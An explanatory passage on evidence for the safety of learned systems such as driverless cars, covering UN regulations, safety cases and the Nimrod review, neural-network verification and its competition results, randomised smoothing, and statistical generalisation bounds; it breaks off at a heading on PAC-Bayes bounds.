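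This flexibility leaves important terms undefined. The draft that Sidley reviewed contained no numerical limits. One of its requirements was that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, objected that nobody can yet measure the "competent and careful" standard, and that manufacturers must address "reasonably foreseeable" situations without being told how many are enough. A later proposal for the guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have manufacturers explain how they apply the standard, but it does not favour any one approach.

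Whether a car passes depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. In the earlier example of careful and reckless drivers, the average risk was 1.9 times a careful driver's, so a car that matched the careful driver would be 47% safer than average. The cars in RAND's early-release scenario, which are 10% safer than average, would fail this standard, but they might pass if the manufacturer defined a careful driver less strictly.

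The Alliance also doubts that any country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft required. This concern is plausible, because an assessor must understand machine learning, simulation and traffic well enough to find defeaters that the company's own engineers missed. The Alliance does have a reason to stress the difficulty, since American carmakers certify their own vehicles and would like to keep doing so. It nevertheless supported adopting the rules and called the safety case a valuable tool.

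#### When the rules take effect

After the June vote on Regulation No. 185, the United Nations (2026) formally notified the member countries on 30 July, which began a six-month period for objections. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted and take effect when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) also gives January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said in June that the rules would enter into force in about a month, which does not match the formal notice for No. 185.

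The Global Technical Regulation has no date for becoming binding on drivers or manufacturers. A favourable vote establishes the regulation, and each country is then expected to begin its own process for adopting all or part of it, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the text into its rules. China's representative described a national regulation based on the draft, with more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

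GlobalAutoRegs reports that the drafting group expects at least two rounds of amendments, with final proposals due by January 2029. The group's list of topics includes remote assistance, which the first versions do not address. An authority reviewing a driverless taxi service in 2027 will therefore have to decide for itself what the safety case should contain about a city-wide power cut.

### Leveson's objection that authors look for confirmation

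Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticised safety cases in 2011. She argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will notice evidence for this conclusion and overlook evidence against it, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. She wants safety engineers to look instead for ways the system could become unsafe.

Her objection applies to the pedestrian detector. A team that needs evidence for the claim "misses at most one in 10,000" will collect encounters with pedestrians and count the misses. It is less likely than a team looking for ways the car could kill someone to think of a person lying on the ground.

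Defenders reply that a good safety case begins with the kind of hazard analysis Leveson recommends, and that independent reviewers can look for what the developer missed. This only partly answers the objection, because a reviewer sees the system through documents the developer wrote and may accept the developer's list of hazards without noticing what is absent. Reviewers would do better if they listed the hazards themselves before reading the case, and if their pay and future work did not depend on approving it.

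The risk of lawsuits can also discourage developers from recording doubts. The Alliance warned that in American lawsuits an injured person's lawyers could demand the safety case and related records, and it asked for protection against the use of internal safety analyses as admissions. Without some protection, a company that writes "we have not tested people lying in the road" may give those lawyers their strongest evidence. But a broad protection could keep victims from learning that the company knew about a danger, so a legislature would have to limit it carefully.

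### The Nimrod review

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which BAE Systems had prepared with the Ministry of Defence's project team a few years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, led an independent review and published his findings in 2009.

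He concluded that fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct, and that the design had carried this danger for decades. A careful safety case was the best opportunity to find it. But the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for some 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified" when it handed over the work. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, did not stop the project team from signing it off.

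The Nimrod safety case had an author, a customer and an independent adviser, much as the new rules for cars require, and all three failed. Assuming that the aircraft was safe because of its long record also misused measured results, since 30 years without this fire did not show that the hot duct was harmless.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", so that their writers would concentrate on what could go wrong. He also wanted them to be shorter and easier to understand, and he wanted the people who operate an aircraft to be more involved in writing them. For a driverless taxi, this would mean asking the remote operators what happens when every car requests help at once. A short case is easier to challenge, but for a system as complicated as a driverless car, it has to refer to a great deal of evidence that few people will read.

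The Alliance makes a related complaint about the UN rules, fearing that heavy documentation will take engineers away from safety work and slow improvements. The Nimrod review partly supports this complaint, but the failure it describes was mainly inattention. The aircraft's documents listed dozens of hazards, and nobody with authority insisted on resolving those still open.

### How much confidence a case deserves

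Even an honest and careful case leaves the regulator with the question of how confident to be in its top claim. Suppose reviewers are 95% confident in each of the detector's four sub-claims, and the top claim needs all four. If the doubts are independent, confidence in the top claim is

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81.

If the same mistake would make all four sub-claims false, the probability that all four are true is 95%. In the worst case, where no two can be false together, it is 80%. The reviewers usually don't know how the doubts are related. They may also have invented the 95% figures, since no experiment measures the probability that a manager will read the monitoring reports. The calculation also assumes that the four sub-claims are enough to establish the top claim, which the example of the person lying in the road makes doubtful.

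In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments. They found examples in which the methods gave implausible answers, and concluded that nobody had yet shown the methods to be a sound basis for deciding whether to release a system. Regulators should therefore be wary of any safety case that sums up confidence in its argument as a single percentage.

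### Assurance 2.0

In 2020, Robin Bloomfield, a safety engineer in London, and John Rushby introduced an approach called Assurance 2.0 to try to answer these criticisms. They argue that a single number can't express confidence in a safety case, and that reviewers should instead ask how well the evidence supports the claims, how thoroughly people have searched for defeaters, and which doubts remain.

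They want each step of the argument to be logically valid, so that if the sub-claims are true, the claim above them must also be true. This is stricter than ordinary practice, in which the sub-claims often only make the conclusion likely. The detector's case does not meet this standard, because a detector with a miss rate of one in 10,000 could still miss everyone of a certain kind, and so might not be safe enough. To make the step valid, the makers must add a claim that the detector misses no recognisable group of people much more often than others. They would then have to look for such groups, and would have a good chance of thinking of people on the ground before a reviewer did.

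Bloomfield and Rushby also want developers to ask how well each piece of evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. In an invented example, a safe detector has a 99% chance of passing a daytime test, and an unsafe one has a 90% chance. The safe detector is only 1.1 times as likely to pass, so a pass is very weak evidence of safety. In a harder test with dummies on the ground, the chances might be 95% and 5%. The safe detector would then be 19 times as likely to pass, so the developers should spend their money on that test. These probabilities are still judgements, but reviewers can argue about one test more easily than about a whole case.

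To counter confirmation bias, developers must search for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong) while they write the case, and record how they resolved each one. Reviewers can then see which objections the team considered and don't have to raise them again. Bloomfield and Rushby's standard for a finished case is indefeasibility, which means the developers are so sure of the argument that they can't think of any credible new information that would change the conclusion. Where some doubt is unavoidable, they must state it, assess the risk and decide openly whether to accept that risk.

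This is a good reply to Leveson, because it makes the search for failures part of the author's job, but it is a weaker reply to the Nimrod review. A team that believes its aircraft is "safe anyway" can list defeaters as carelessly as it listed hazards, and the team decides which new information is credible. Driverless cars also meet situations that nobody has imagined, so makers acting in good faith can still miss a defeater that later turns up on the road. Researchers have little direct evidence on whether safety cases of either kind reduce accidents. The UN rules could produce some, if regulators publish the occurrences that manufacturers report and compare them with the claims they approved.

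## What can be proved about a neural network

A safety case can use a mathematical proof as evidence, but what researchers can prove about a neural network depends largely on how many inputs it has. Proofs about small control networks with a handful of inputs now often take seconds. Researchers can also prove properties of networks that process images, but usually only for changes to the image much smaller than those a camera records on the road.

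### Local robustness

Researchers most often try to prove local robustness. Take a network *f*, one particular input *a*, and a size ε. The network is locally robust at *a* if

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*a*) for every *x* such that |*xᵢ* − *aᵢ*| ≤ ε for all *i*.

For a photograph, each *aᵢ* is the brightness of one pixel in one colour, and ε is the largest change allowed in any of them. Even a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such numbers. If each can move up or down by as much as two brightness levels, there are 5³⁰⁷², or about 10²¹⁴⁷, possible pictures. A proof covers all of these pictures, which are too many to test one by one.

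Local robustness means that the network's answer stays the same under small changes to the picture, not that the answer is correct. A network that labels a pedestrian as a lamp-post in *a*, and in every picture close to *a*, is locally robust at *a*. The proof also covers only pictures close to *a*, so it has to be repeated for each new photograph.

### A proof with interval bounds

The simplest proof method follows the whole range of possible inputs through the network, one layer at a time. Suppose a toy network has two sensor readings as inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and tells a car to stop when its output *y* is positive. It has two hidden units, each of which outputs zero if its sum is negative:

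*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)
*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.5)
*y* = *h*₂ − *h*₁.

When both readings are 0.5, *y* is 0.5 and the car stops. The engineers want to prove that it still stops if each reading is off by up to 0.1, which puts both in [0.4, 0.6].

- The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so *h*₁ is at most 0.2.
- The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.5 lies between 0.3 and 0.7, so *h*₂ is at least 0.3.
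- Therefore *y* is at least 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1.

Since 0.1 is positive, the car stops for every pair of readings in the range. This is a complete proof, and it took about as much arithmetic as running the network twice.

If each reading can be off by up to 0.15, both lie in [0.35, 0.65]. The same steps then give *h*₁ ≤ 0.3 and *h*₂ ≥ 0.2, so *y* ≥ −0.1. The engineers can no longer rule out a negative output, even though the network is still safe because the true minimum of *y* is 0.2.

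The method fails because it treats the two units as independent, although both depend on the same sensor readings. *h*₁ reaches 0.3 only when *x*₁ is 0.65, and *h*₂ falls to 0.2 only when *x*₁ is 0.35, so no single pair of readings can produce both values. In a deep network these errors build up from layer to layer, and the final bounds may be too loose to prove anything.

### Closing the gap by splitting cases

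A complete method is one that, given enough time, always finds either a proof or a counterexample. It gets there by splitting the problem into cases. In the toy network, *h*₂ is always positive on the wider range, so only *h*₁ needs a split:

- If *x*₁ ≤ *x*₂, then *h*₁ = 0 and *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.35 + 0.35 − 0.5 = 0.2.
- If *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, then *y* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.5) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2*x*₂ − 0.5, which is also at least 0.2.

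The two cases cover everything, so the car always stops.

A verifier can instead split the range of inputs into pieces. Cutting both ranges at 0.5 gives four smaller squares, and plain interval bounds give a positive minimum on each (0.05 on two and 0.35 on the others). This works well when there are few inputs. Cutting every input range once makes 2² = 4 pieces here and 2⁵ = 32 for a network with five inputs, but 2³⁰⁷² for the tiny colour picture.

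Splitting on units has the same problem, because each undecided unit doubles the number of cases. With 300 undecided units, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Cleverer methods avoid most of these cases, but probably no method can do so for every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues state in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, the same kind of difficulty that Young reported for systems that check themselves. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve every instance of such a problem quickly.

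Reluplex, the paper's verifier, often does much better than the worst case because it delays splitting as long as possible. It first looks for values that fit the network's equations, then repairs those that break the max(0, …) rule, and splits on a unit only after several repairs. Katz and colleagues often found that after Reluplex split on about a tenth of the units, the bounds determined the rest.

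### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

Reluplex was tested on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. The system's designers had stored the right advice for each situation in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which might be too large for certified aircraft hardware. They trained 45 small networks to replace the table, which together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 hidden units in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right.

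Engineers had tested an earlier version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the inputs vary continuously, so tests can't cover every possible input. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties that the networks should have. For example, if the intruder is directly ahead (within stated limits), the network must never advise "clear of conflict". If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network must advise a strong right turn.

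Some properties applied to many networks and others to only one, for a total of 171 checks. Reluplex proved the property in 130 of them, found a counterexample in 36 and ran out of time in five. It proved the rule about an intruder directly ahead for all 42 networks to which the rule applied. The slowest set of proofs, on 41 networks, took about four and a half days of computing.

Of the 36 violations, 35 were of a property requiring that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is distant and slow. The researchers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks are biased towards repeating their previous advice. So the verifier had mostly found a mistake in the specification, which is useful but also shows how much a proof depends on someone having written down the right property.

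ACAS Xu is unusually well suited to proof because it has few inputs, each with a physical meaning, and the lookup table had already defined the right advice. The proofs also assume that the measured distance to the other aircraft is correct, which is the gap Bensalem and colleagues found in a similar specification.

### What verifiers could do by 2026

Since 2020 researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition. The organisers run every verifier on hardware of equal cost. Whoever proposes a set of problems chooses the time limit for each *instance*, which is one network with one property to check. The 2026 competition had 13 verifiers and 24 sets of problems in its main track (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The 2025 competition had eight teams and 16 sets (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues,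 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

α,β-CROWN, the winner in 2026, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track instances, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 and found a counterexample in 1,182. The table shows its results on seven of the sets.

| What the network does | Size of network or picture | Instances | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
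| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 weights | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Steers a taxiing aircraft by camera | 203,000 weights | 60 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Sorts small photographs into 200 classes | 3.6 million weights | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Sorts larger photographs (VGG16) | 138 million weights | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds objects (simplified YOLO) | 52 × 52 pixels | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Recognises indoor objects from a moving camera | 0.5 to 7.4 million weights | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
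| Recognises traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million weights | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Verification tools have improved since 2017. Three tools solved every ACAS Xu instance within the time limit of about two minutes, and many published times are around two seconds. VGG16 is also far larger than the limit of about 10,000 hidden units that Bensalem and colleagues gave for bounding methods in 2023.

Much of the improvement comes from replacing intervals with sloping lines, which keep track of which inputs a unit depends on. In the toy network with the wider range, the line 0.5(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + 0.15 never falls below *h*₁. If a verifier subtracts this line from *h*₂, it gets

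*y* ≥ 0.5*x*₁ + 1.5*x*₂ − 0.65,

which is at least 0.05 when both inputs are at least 0.35. This proves that the car stops without splitting any cases. α,β-CROWN calculates such lines on a graphics processor, adjusts their slopes to tighten the result, and splits only where a gap remains.

The 94% is not a reliable estimate of the share of safety questions that a verifier can answer. One set, about classifying sentences with a network of 4,000 weights, supplies 1,080 of the instances, and the winner solved them all. Without that set, the share is 91%. The proposers also shape the problems to suit the tools. For instance, the vision transformers have only two or three layers, and the object detector is a version of YOLO whose main part the proposers replaced with a much smaller network. Some of the VGG16 instances allow changes to only one pixel.

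The traffic-sign results matter most for driving, and they are the worst in the table. The test used three pictures for each of three networks and allowed every pixel to change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 levels. No tool proved any of the 45 instances, and the winner found counterexamples for 36. Only 27 instances allow changes of 5 levels or more, so at least nine of the counterexamples involved changes of 3 levels or less. The sample is small, and these networks may be unusually fragile because they use weights of only +1 and −1 to save power. But two of them recognised over 95% of German signs correctly in ordinary tests, and a buyer who saw only that figure would not have suspected the problem.

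Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks that sort small pictures into ten classes. One was right on 83.5% of test pictures, and for 66.0% the verifier could also prove that changing the pixel values by up to 2 levels in 255 would not alter the answer. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 levels, the two figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary networks get well over 90% of these pictures right. A hospital would be unlikely to accept a diagnostic tool that lost this much accuracy to become robust to changes too small for a radiologist to notice.

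### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing provides a different kind of guarantee for large networks, without analysing their internal workings. The developer makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common answer. The guarantee applies to that majority answer, not to the network's answer on the original picture. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked out how strong the guarantee is.

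Suppose the noise on each pixel follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let *p*A be the probability that the network gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and *p*B the probability of the runner-up. The majority answer then stays the same for every change to the picture smaller than

*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because a normally distributed quantity has a 90% chance of being less than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. If σ is 0.25, *p*A is 0.9 and *p*B is 0.1, then

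*R* = 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32.

*R* measures the total change to the picture as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, where black is 0 and white is 1. Someone could therefore make one pixel value 0.32 brighter without affecting the answer. If they spread the change evenly over the 150,528 values in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, each could change by only 0.32 ÷ √150,528 ≈ 0.0008, or about a fifth of one brightness level in 255.

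The formula is a theorem, but nobody knows *p*A exactly for a real network, so the developer has to estimate it from a sample of noisy copies. Even if the network gives the same answer on all of 1,000 copies, the developer can say with 99.9% confidence only that *p*A is at least 0.993. The guarantee therefore has a small chance of being wrong. If a hospital used this procedure on a million scans, up to about 1,000 of the guarantees could be false. Using more copies reduces this risk but can't eliminate it. An advantage over road and clinical tests is that the developer generates the noise and so knows its distribution exactly.

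Speed is also a difficulty. A car that handles 20 pictures a second would need to run its network 20,000 times a second to use 1,000 copies of each picture. The method is much more likely to be practical for a diagnostic tool that can take a minute over each scan.

### Proofs for a whole control loop

A network's steady answer to one picture is of little use to a passenger if the vehicle doesn't go where it should. Researchers have therefore tried to prove properties of the entire loop, in which a camera takes a picture, the network chooses how to steer, the vehicle moves, and the camera takes another picture.

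The best-known example that uses a camera is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway or taxiway. In 2021 Sydney Katz and colleagues at Stanford University tried to prove that such an aircraft would stay on the runway and move towards its centre line. They could not run the proof over all possible pictures, so they trained a second network, a generator, to produce the picture the camera would see from a given position. Its four inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, the angle of its heading, and two values that stand for everything else that changes the view. The researchers then joined the generator to the steering network. The combined network takes those four inputs instead of a camera picture, so a verifier could handle it much as it handles ACAS Xu.

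To complete the proof, the verifier divides the possible positions and headings into small cells and bounds the steering command for each. It then uses the equations of motion to work out which cells the aircraft could reach next, and repeats this until it finds no new cells. If none of the reachable cells is off the runway, the aircraft stays on it.

A simplified example, with invented figures, shows how bounds on the network can be used to limit how far the aircraft is from the line. Suppose the verifier proves that each steering step removes between 20% and 80% of any offset up to 5 metres. At most 80% of the offset remains after one step, and at most 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% after ten, so an aircraft that starts 5 metres from the line is within about 0.54 metres of it after ten steps.

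This controller appears in the second row of the competition table. The tools check whether its output stays close to that of a set of simple linear formulas. If it does, engineers can use the formulas in its place to analyse the control loop. For another controller in the competition, which flies a small drone, the winning tool proved stability in 68 of 80 regions and found violations in the other 12, although the test used another small network to represent the drone's physics.

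These proofs are the most impressive in the field because they concern where the vehicle goes. But the taxiing proof holds only for pictures that the generator can produce. If the generator cannot produce a wet runway or the shadow of another aircraft, the proof does not cover them. Sydney Katz and her colleagues recognised this and measured how well the generator covered realistic pictures. That measurement is a test on data, so the guarantee for the real aircraft is only as reliable as the test.

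### Fog and other realistic changes

Most proofs about pictures allow each pixel to change independently by a small amount. Real changes are usually large, and they affect many pixels together. Suppose a pedestrian's dark coat has a brightness of 30 out of 255, and light fog mixes 20% of a grey of brightness 200 into the picture. The coat's brightness becomes

0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 200 = 64.

It has changed by 34 levels, whereas the networks trained for easy verification had proofs for changes of up to 2 or 8 levels. No good detector could pass a proof at 34 levels, because the proof would have to cover every possible pattern of change that large, including patterns that erase the pedestrian.

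Engineers can do better by describing the realistic change with a formula. The fog in this example depends on one number, the share of grey, and a verifier can check the network for every share from 0 to 30%. This is often easier than checking independent changes to thousands of pixels. But the proof covers only fog that follows the formula. Real fog follows it only roughly, because it is thicker in front of distant objects and glows around headlamps.

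For the indoor-object networks in the table, Ladner and colleagues report that 99 of 100 instances involving camera movement were solved. The movements are tiny, though, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 15 metres per second covers in less than a millionth of a second. Proofs over realistic movements would need either far more cases or a much better description of how a scene changes as the camera moves.

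### Rounding errors

A verifier usually treats a network as if it used exact arithmetic, but computers round. With the 32-bit numbers that many networks use, 16,777,216 + 1 comes out as 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, whereas doing the subtraction before adding 1 gives 1. The same network can therefore give slightly different outputs on two chips that add numbers in different orders.

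In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed that an attacker can exploit this. They looked for pictures on which a network only just passed a complete verifier's robustness check. They then found small changes to these pictures, within the permitted size, that made the real network give a different answer, although the verifier had ruled out any such change. They also built networks with weights chosen to make a second, faster kind of verifier give wrong results.

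Katz and colleagues had acknowledged that Reluplex rounds its calculations and so does not strictly guarantee its answers. The problem persists in 2026. On a new set of 50 cruise-control instances, α,β-CROWN claimed 34 proofs and two other tools each claimed 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one instance counted as both proved and violated, yet no tool lost points. The rules permit this when the counterexample is valid only within the organisers' tolerance of 0.0001 in the network's output.

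Rounding matters less than fog for most safety purposes. In the toy network, *y* was at least 0.1, so no ordinary rounding error could make it negative. Engineers can require a margin like this, or use a tool that can round every bound in the cautious direction, such as the verifier PyRAT. Rounding is a serious problem when an attacker is looking for weak spots, or when the makers' claim is at the limit of what the tool can prove.

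Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers marked wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. A wrong claim of proof is particularly hard to catch. On the small vision transformers, a tool called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 instances, and α,β-CROWN for 123. Nobody produced a counterexample, so ACT received full marks, although it had given ten wrong answers elsewhere. The organisers hope eventually to make each tool output a proof that a separate program can check. Until then, a regulator who receives a "verified" network should ask for the same result from a second, independently written tool.

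### Claims that safe learned systems are impossible

Two unreviewed papers from 2025 claim that all such efforts must fail. Yao (2025), in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, argues that any network powerful enough to be useful must be full of points where a tiny change in the input causes a catastrophic change in the output. The argument has three main steps:

1. According to a theorem by the mathematician Hassler Whitney, almost every smooth function is dense with singularities, which Yao treats as catastrophes.
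2. Neural networks can approximate any continuous function, including these.
3. Real tasks need such functions, as shown by the small changes to pictures that fool every network.

The first step misstates the theorem. Whitney showed that the typical singularities of smooth maps from one plane to another are folds, which lie along curves, and cusps, which are isolated points. These singularities therefore do not fill the plane. They are also not sudden jumps. For example, the function *x*² has a fold at zero, where its output barely changes.

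The second step fails because a property of networks as a family need not hold for each network. Some networks can approximate wildly unstable functions, but others can approximate a constant, and training does not pick one at random. Yao's version for networks with max(0, …) units has a similar flaw, because it counts every boundary between two linear pieces as a catastrophe. The toy network has such a boundary along the line *x*₁ = *x*₂, through the middle of the range of inputs, but its output is continuous there and the car stops on both sides.

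A counterexample refutes one of the theorems, which is that the safe share of the inputs shrinks towards zero as the number of neurons or parameters grows. Adding a million units with no influence on the output makes the toy network enormous by Yao's measure, but the proof that the car stops still holds. The theorem's formula also makes the safe share smaller when the permitted change in the input is smaller, which is the wrong way round.

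Some evidence supports the third step. Researchers have misled nearly every accurate image network they have attacked by making small changes to the input images, and the networks that come with proofs against such changes are much less accurate. The paper doesn't show whether this reflects a fundamental limit or just the training methods people have tried so far.

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) offers five further arguments, of which the one about computing time is the most relevant here. Yao argues that verifying safety is coNP-complete, the counterpart of the 2017 NP-completeness result. This means that no method is likely to be fast for every system, but engineers may still be able to verify the particular system they have built, as they did for ACAS Xu. Yao also argues that safe systems have "measure zero", so a randomly chosen system would almost never be safe. But engineers don't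 choose systems at random. Networks with a particular weight equal to exactly zero also have measure zero, and a programmer can make one by setting that weight to zero.

The paper also describes a paradox. People use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules for a task, yet to teach a system safety they would need examples that cover all the rules. This version of the specification objection to guarantees is somewhat persuasive for a pedestrian detector, but it fails as a general proof because some safety rules, such as staying on the runway, are short even when the task is complicated. Yao also lists limiting a system's capability, so that people can still verify it, as one of three ways forward, which implies that a narrow learned system with a proof of safety is possible.

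### What would show that proof can reach real perception systems

Existing results do not settle whether anyone will prove something useful about the networks that read medical scans and drive cars. A carmaker could largely settle this by proving that the detector it sells, running at full resolution on the car's own chip, reports every person in the lane within 30 metres for every image in a precisely described set. The set would cover continuous ranges of fog, glare, clothing, posture and distance. A separate program would check the proof, including its treatment of rounding errors.

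An independent team would then have the harder job of driving in cities the makers had not used, recording people in the road, and counting how many of the pictures belong to the set, within the tolerance the proof allows. If 99,999 out of 100,000 did, the proof would cover nearly everything the car meets. If only 60,000 did, even a rigorous proof would be of little use to pedestrians.

The attempt could also fail, because as makers widen the set to include more real pictures, verifiers might find that every detector accurate enough to sell still misses some people. If several teams got this result with different designs, regulators would have good reason to stop waiting for proofs about perception and focus on other evidence. Even a success would depend partly on such evidence, because the count of pictures inside the set comes from a sample of roads.

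## What can be guaranteed from data

A sample of road scenes or medical scans can support a statistical guarantee about a network's error rate if the sample and the later use of the system meet certain conditions.

### The guarantee from a held-out test

Suppose a developer runs a finished network on *n* independent test cases and counts the errors. The network also has a true error rate, which is the share it would get wrong in an endless supply of cases from the same source. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far apart the two rates are likely to be:

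P(|measured rate − true rate| ≥ *t*) ≤ 2e^(−2*nt*²).

For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for *t*. With 10,000 cases,

*t* = √(ln(2 ÷ 0.05) ÷ (2 × 10,000)) ≈ 0.0136.

The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the true error rate is within about 1.4 percentage points of the measured one. This holds for a network of any size, even if nobody knows how it works.

The carmaker's held-out test set contained only 2,000 photographs, which widens the margin to 3.0 points, so the measured error rate of 2% is compatible with a true rate of 5%. Sharper inequalities narrow the margin when errors are uncommon. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) uses one that, for a measured rate of 2% on 10,000 cases, puts the true rate between about 1.6% and 2.4%. Estimating the rate of very rare failures requires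 far larger samples, which is the main difficulty in road testing.

The cases must be independent. Ten thousand frames from one drive may show only a few hundred different people, in which case they provide much weaker evidence than 10,000 separate encounters.

The developer must also finish the network before looking at the test results. If she tries 100 networks on the same cases and keeps the best, she needs all 100 measured rates to be close to the true ones. She therefore replaces the 2 inside the logarithm with 200, which increases the margin from 1.4 to 2.0 points.

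Finally, future cases must come from the same source as the test cases. With ten million independent summer photographs, the carmaker would know its detector's summer error rate to within 0.05 percentage points, but the inequality would still guarantee nothing about the error rate in January.

### Why classical bounds fail for large networks

A held-out test measures how well a network does on new cases but does not explain why. Theorists would like a generalisation bound that developers can calculate from the training data, partly because explaining why a network does well might show when it will stop doing so. A good bound would also let developers train on the cases they now set aside for testing, which matters for a rare disease with few scans.

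Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply directly to the training error, because training chose the network to fit those very cases. One solution is to extend the calculation for 100 networks to every network that training could possibly produce. Take a network with 1,649,402 weights, each stored in 32 bits. There are 2^52,780,864 such networks, and with 50,000 training pictures the margin becomes

√(36.6 million ÷ 100,000) ≈ 19,

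or 1,900 percentage points. Since no error rate can exceed 100%, this bound is true but useless. Researchers call such bounds vacuous.

Classical theory improves on this by counting patterns of answers instead of networks. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain it plainly in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. Its central idea is capacity, a measure of how flexibly a class of models can fit any set of cases. For example, straight lines can separate three points on a page in every possible way, unless the points lie in a row, but there is no set of four points for which they can do this. If a class has low capacity compared with the number of training cases, the training error is a good guide to the true error, whatever the source of the data.

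Capacity does not always match the number of adjustable parameters. For example, the curves sin(α*x*) have one parameter, α, but unlimited capacity. Dziugaite and Roy note that a neural network's capacity is typically at least as large as its number of weights. The classical bounds therefore become useful only when there are at least as many training cases as weights, but modern networks usually have far more weights than cases.

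Defenders of the classical theory could reply that training may reach only a small and simple subset of the possible networks, so the capacity that matters would be low.

### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes such as cats and trucks, and gave every training picture a random label, so that a network could only memorize the labels. They then trained ordinary networks on these pictures with the same settings as before. The table shows the results for one of them, the network with 1,649,402 weights from the earlier calculation.

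| Training labels | Right on training pictures | Right on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

The network memorised all the random labels, but on new pictures it did no better than guessing, which is right 10% of the time. Training took only slightly longer than with the true labels. On ImageNet, which has about a million training pictures in 1,000 classes, a larger network learned 95.2% of the random labels.

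A bound based on capacity depends on the type of network and the number of cases, but not on the labels, so it is the same for both rows of the table. In the lower row, the error rate is 0% on training pictures and about 90% on new ones. A valid bound must therefore allow a gap of at least about 90 points in both rows, even though the true gap in the upper row is 14 points. The experiment also rules out the defenders' reply, because it shows that training can reach networks that fit meaningless labels.

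Zhang and colleagues also examined regularisation, a group of techniques that discourage complicated solutions. They studied three such techniques, none of which were used in the networks in the table. Adding two of them, random cropping of the training pictures and a penalty on large weights, raised accuracy on new pictures to about 89%. These two techniques help, but the network does most of its generalising without them.

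Medical labels add a further problem because some are bound to be wrong. Suppose experts disagree so much that even the best possible tool would mismatch 5% of the labels on new scans. A network that fits every training label has a training error of zero, so its error on new scans must be at least 5 percentage points higher, however many scans the hospital collects. Sterkenburg and colleagues use this argument to show why no bound on the gap between the two errors can shrink to zero for networks that fit their data perfectly.

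Many researchers believe that training favours the simplest of the networks that fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this view relies on the authority of the classical theory, whose theorem concerns the capacity of a whole class of models rather than the simplicity of one model. They know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of one model with good results on new cases. Simplicity also depends on the mathematical language used, since a description that is short in one language may be long in another. A preference for simplicity may still exist and matter, but a developer cannot yet turn it into a guarantee.

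### PAC-Bayes bounds

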